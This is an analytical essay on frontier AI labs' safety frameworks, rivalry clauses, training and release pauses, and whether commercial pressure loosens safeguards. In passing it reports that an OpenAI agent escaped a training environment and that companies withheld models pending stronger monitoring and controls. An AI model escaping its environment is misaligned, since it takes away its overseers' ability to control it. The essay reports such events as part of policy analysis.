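OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

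Google DeepMind had included a vaguer clause in version 2.0 of its framework two months earlier. The clause described some of the framework's measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether the company adopted them might depend on what other organizations did.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had three commitments that depend on competitors. The last column of the table shows what happens to each commitment if nobody can tell whether its condition holds.

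| Clause | Condition | Consequence | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weaker rivals | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements | OpenAI keeps its requirements |
| Anthropic, clear lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Anthropic must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Anthropic may continue |
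| Anthropic, careful rivals | Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Anthropic must match their overall protection, delaying if necessary | Anthropic may continue |
| Anthropic, better safeguard | A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that costs no more | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but needn't delay a model | No duty |

Companies keep most of their unreleased work secret, so evidence about rivals will usually be unclear. When it is, OpenAI's clause leaves the stricter rule in place, while the clauses that could make Anthropic delay a model have no effect. Anthropic could reply that a duty to stop on weak evidence would make it pause while a rival continued in secret, which it wants to avoid. That is a fair point, but it means outsiders should expect Anthropic's clauses to apply rarely.

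A different weakness of OpenAI's clause is that one careless developer could lead OpenAI to lower its requirements to just above that developer's poor standard, though never below it. OpenAI would at least have to acknowledge the change, which would make it visible.

### Does pausing alone make things worse?

Anthropic makes its commitments depend on what rivals do because it sees a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers slowed down but one developer gains little by slowing down alone. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Some safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve. When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called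 its highest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers. If advanced AI goes well 80% of the time when the careful company builds it first, but only 60% of the time when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet.

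The example leaves out two things, and both weaken the case for continuing. First, the careful company may not win. If it has an even chance, continuing gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60%, or 70%, which is still better than the 60% from stopping. Second, its participation may speed up the race. If that lowers both success rates by 10 percentage points, continuing gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50%, or 60%, the same as stopping. The argument depends heavily on how much one more company at the front accelerates the others. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and says that Anthropic could still influence others for the better from behind, though less strongly. Mowshowitz uses this concession against him, since the case for staying in front is weaker if Anthropic can set an example from second place.

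Another objection is that Anthropic gave up a commitment because of a forecast about its rivals, before any rival had forced it to. Anthropic says in its policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Race to the Top, because if companies copy good practices, a pause might spread too. The best reply is that companies copy what they can afford. Anthropic says it could add its ASL-3 protections unilaterally "at reasonable costs", but it doubts that this will be true of stricter protections.

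OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, which provides a rough test of this argument. Its main rival, Anthropic, said at the time that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. So Anthropic kept going, as the argument predicts. But OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and the model led Epoch AI's general index that month. Pausing alone for two weeks doesn't seem to have put OpenAI behind, though a six-month pause might have.

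### Amodei's two essays

Amodei changed his view on slowing AI development during 2026. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January he thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. On September 12, 25 days after OpenAI had described its pause, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing down. His reasons were that models were increasingly helping to build their successors and that the industry had suffered a string of safety incidents, including some at Anthropic.

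The essay proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards that limit the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally coordinate. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first step, which opens the company to scrutiny but doesn't slow it down. Puel called Anthropic's unilateral measures modest.

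The second essay, on November 30, went further. It described four restrictions that Anthropic had placed on itself.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | No end date | Misuse classifiers not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
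| Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection of the weights, and better alignment |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | A first step toward a speed limit |

News coverage often treated the pretraining pause and the release pause as one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, ties the six weeks to a model's release. Anthropic gave that figure only for pretraining, and it may extend that pause if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The release pause ends when the classifiers are good enough.

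The release pause matters most for measuring lags, because if Anthropic keeps a model from the public until its classifiers are ready, the public safeguard lag can't rise above zero. Late safeguards delay the company's revenue instead. Some launches slipped for this reason, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. This is good evidence that it is making a real sacrifice. It also suggests that safeguards work had been understaffed, which is one way competition can lengthen a lag.

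### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei called the pretraining delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates, it grows by about 25% in six weeks.

The delay looks much smaller as a safety measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

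The group was more positive about the 14-day wait, because it keeps a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. If a company waited this long before using each new model throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain, but they still show that the restriction with the highest commercial cost needn't be the one that reduces risk most.

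Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about the goal. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, while the AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations fail, the group would want companies to resume as slowly as they can without losing to China.

Other critics doubt that the delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training schedule. Another reader replied that a false public claim would probably lead someone to blow the whistle, and that the staff transfers would be an odd addition to a sham.

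In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the first essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. A limit on every company's speed does benefit the leader, but Anthropic's delays in November applied only to itself.

### What investors made of it

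Investors did not punish Anthropic for delaying the training of its latest model over safety concerns. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had listed 11 days earlier, in the largest initial public offering on record.

The rise doesn't prove that investors reward delays either. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Those rumors may have attracted buyers. The shares were up about 7% at the open and more than doubled that gain during the day. OpenAI called for shared limits before the market closed, which may have led some investors to expect a rival to slow down too. With so many possible causes, one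 day's price is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

Anthropic's prospectus may be better evidence, because a company faces legal consequences for misleading investors. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. Twenty days later, it announced the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait. The essay doesn't give the date of the decision to delay pretraining, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made it before or after selling the shares.

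### OpenAI wants everyone to slow down together

OpenAI published its own position later on November 30. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

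OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This has the advantage of being a number, unlike most capability thresholds. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or provide a penalty. A month earlier, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* had predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree.

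OpenAI reasons much as Anthropic does, that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. It disclosed that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Altman also said in September that shifting the focus to safety would be worth the cost because it would maintain confidence in US companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). At the same time, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition as a source of progress and choice, and as a protection against concentrated power.

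By contrast, Google DeepMind, the third leading company, credited self-improvement on November 29 for a leap in its Gemini models. As long as one of the three companies advertises its speed, the other two can each say the conditions for a shared slowdown don't exist.

### Three tests for commercial pressure

It is easy to allege that commercial pressure caused a delay or a loosened rule, since almost any such change benefits somebody. To be convincing, that explanation needs to predict something that explanations based on slow testing, board approval or legal deadlines don't.

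One prediction is that companies loosen their rules shortly before launches. Anthropic and OpenAI have published six versions of their safety frameworks that clearly loosen at least one rule.

| Version | In force from | Next notable model | Days until launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 |
| Anthropic 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 52 |
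| OpenAI 2 | April 15, 2025 | o3 | 1 |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Mythos | About 42 |
| Anthropic 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 14 |

Four of the six came within 14 days of a launch. If a company launches a notable model every two or three months, those 14-day periods cover about 16 to 23% of all days, so about one of the six would fall in them by chance. The probability of four or more doing so by chance is below 3%.

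That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 14-day limit is just long enough to include version 3.3, which also tightened some rules, and smaller model releases in between make a near match more likely. The clustering is probably real, but it also has an innocent explanation. Developers find unclear rules while testing a new model and naturally want to fix them before the release. Revisions that tighten the rules can come just as close to a launch. Google DeepMind published its stricter version 2.0 one day before it opened Gemini 2.0 to everyone.

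A second prediction is that companies hurry their decisions when a rival has just released a model. Astra is the only case with detailed dates. OpenAI declared the model Critical on September 1, the same day that Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1, and released Astra two days later. The timing fits the prediction, but OpenAI had spent 26 days on the determination and had no earlier Critical model to compare it with, so nobody can say whether the determination would have taken longer without a rival.

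There is slightly more evidence that labs respond to rivals' safeguards. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and it matched the promise on evaluators within a day. In biology, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their safeguards 56 and 71 days after Anthropic did. But both had been preparing for models near their thresholds, so they might have acted then anyway.

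The third test is whether companies give up revenue when their safeguards are late. Since April 2026 they have repeatedly restricted or delayed models rather than release them and fix the safeguards afterwards, so commercial pressure does not always prevail. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected users, OpenAI slowed Astra and paused training in August and again in September, and Anthropic stopped general releases in November. Axios wrote that slowing Astra might be the first time a leading lab had committed to delaying one of its own models over cyber risk.

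However, Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards after less than two months because they were blocking ordinary research. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases circumstances force its decision.

Neither company has published how much revenue its delays cost. The delays also came at a time of hacking incidents, protests and calls for new laws, when looking careful had commercial value. A delay that protects a company's reputation may be good business, so even losing short-term revenue can't show that safety outweighed profit.

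The evidence consists of six loosened texts, one race with known dates and a few delays, nearly all from two companies. That is too little to measure how much of any lag competition causes, but it rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which a company never holds back a model it could sell. For a better test, companies would need to publish the planned and actual date of each launch and the safeguard that caused any delay.
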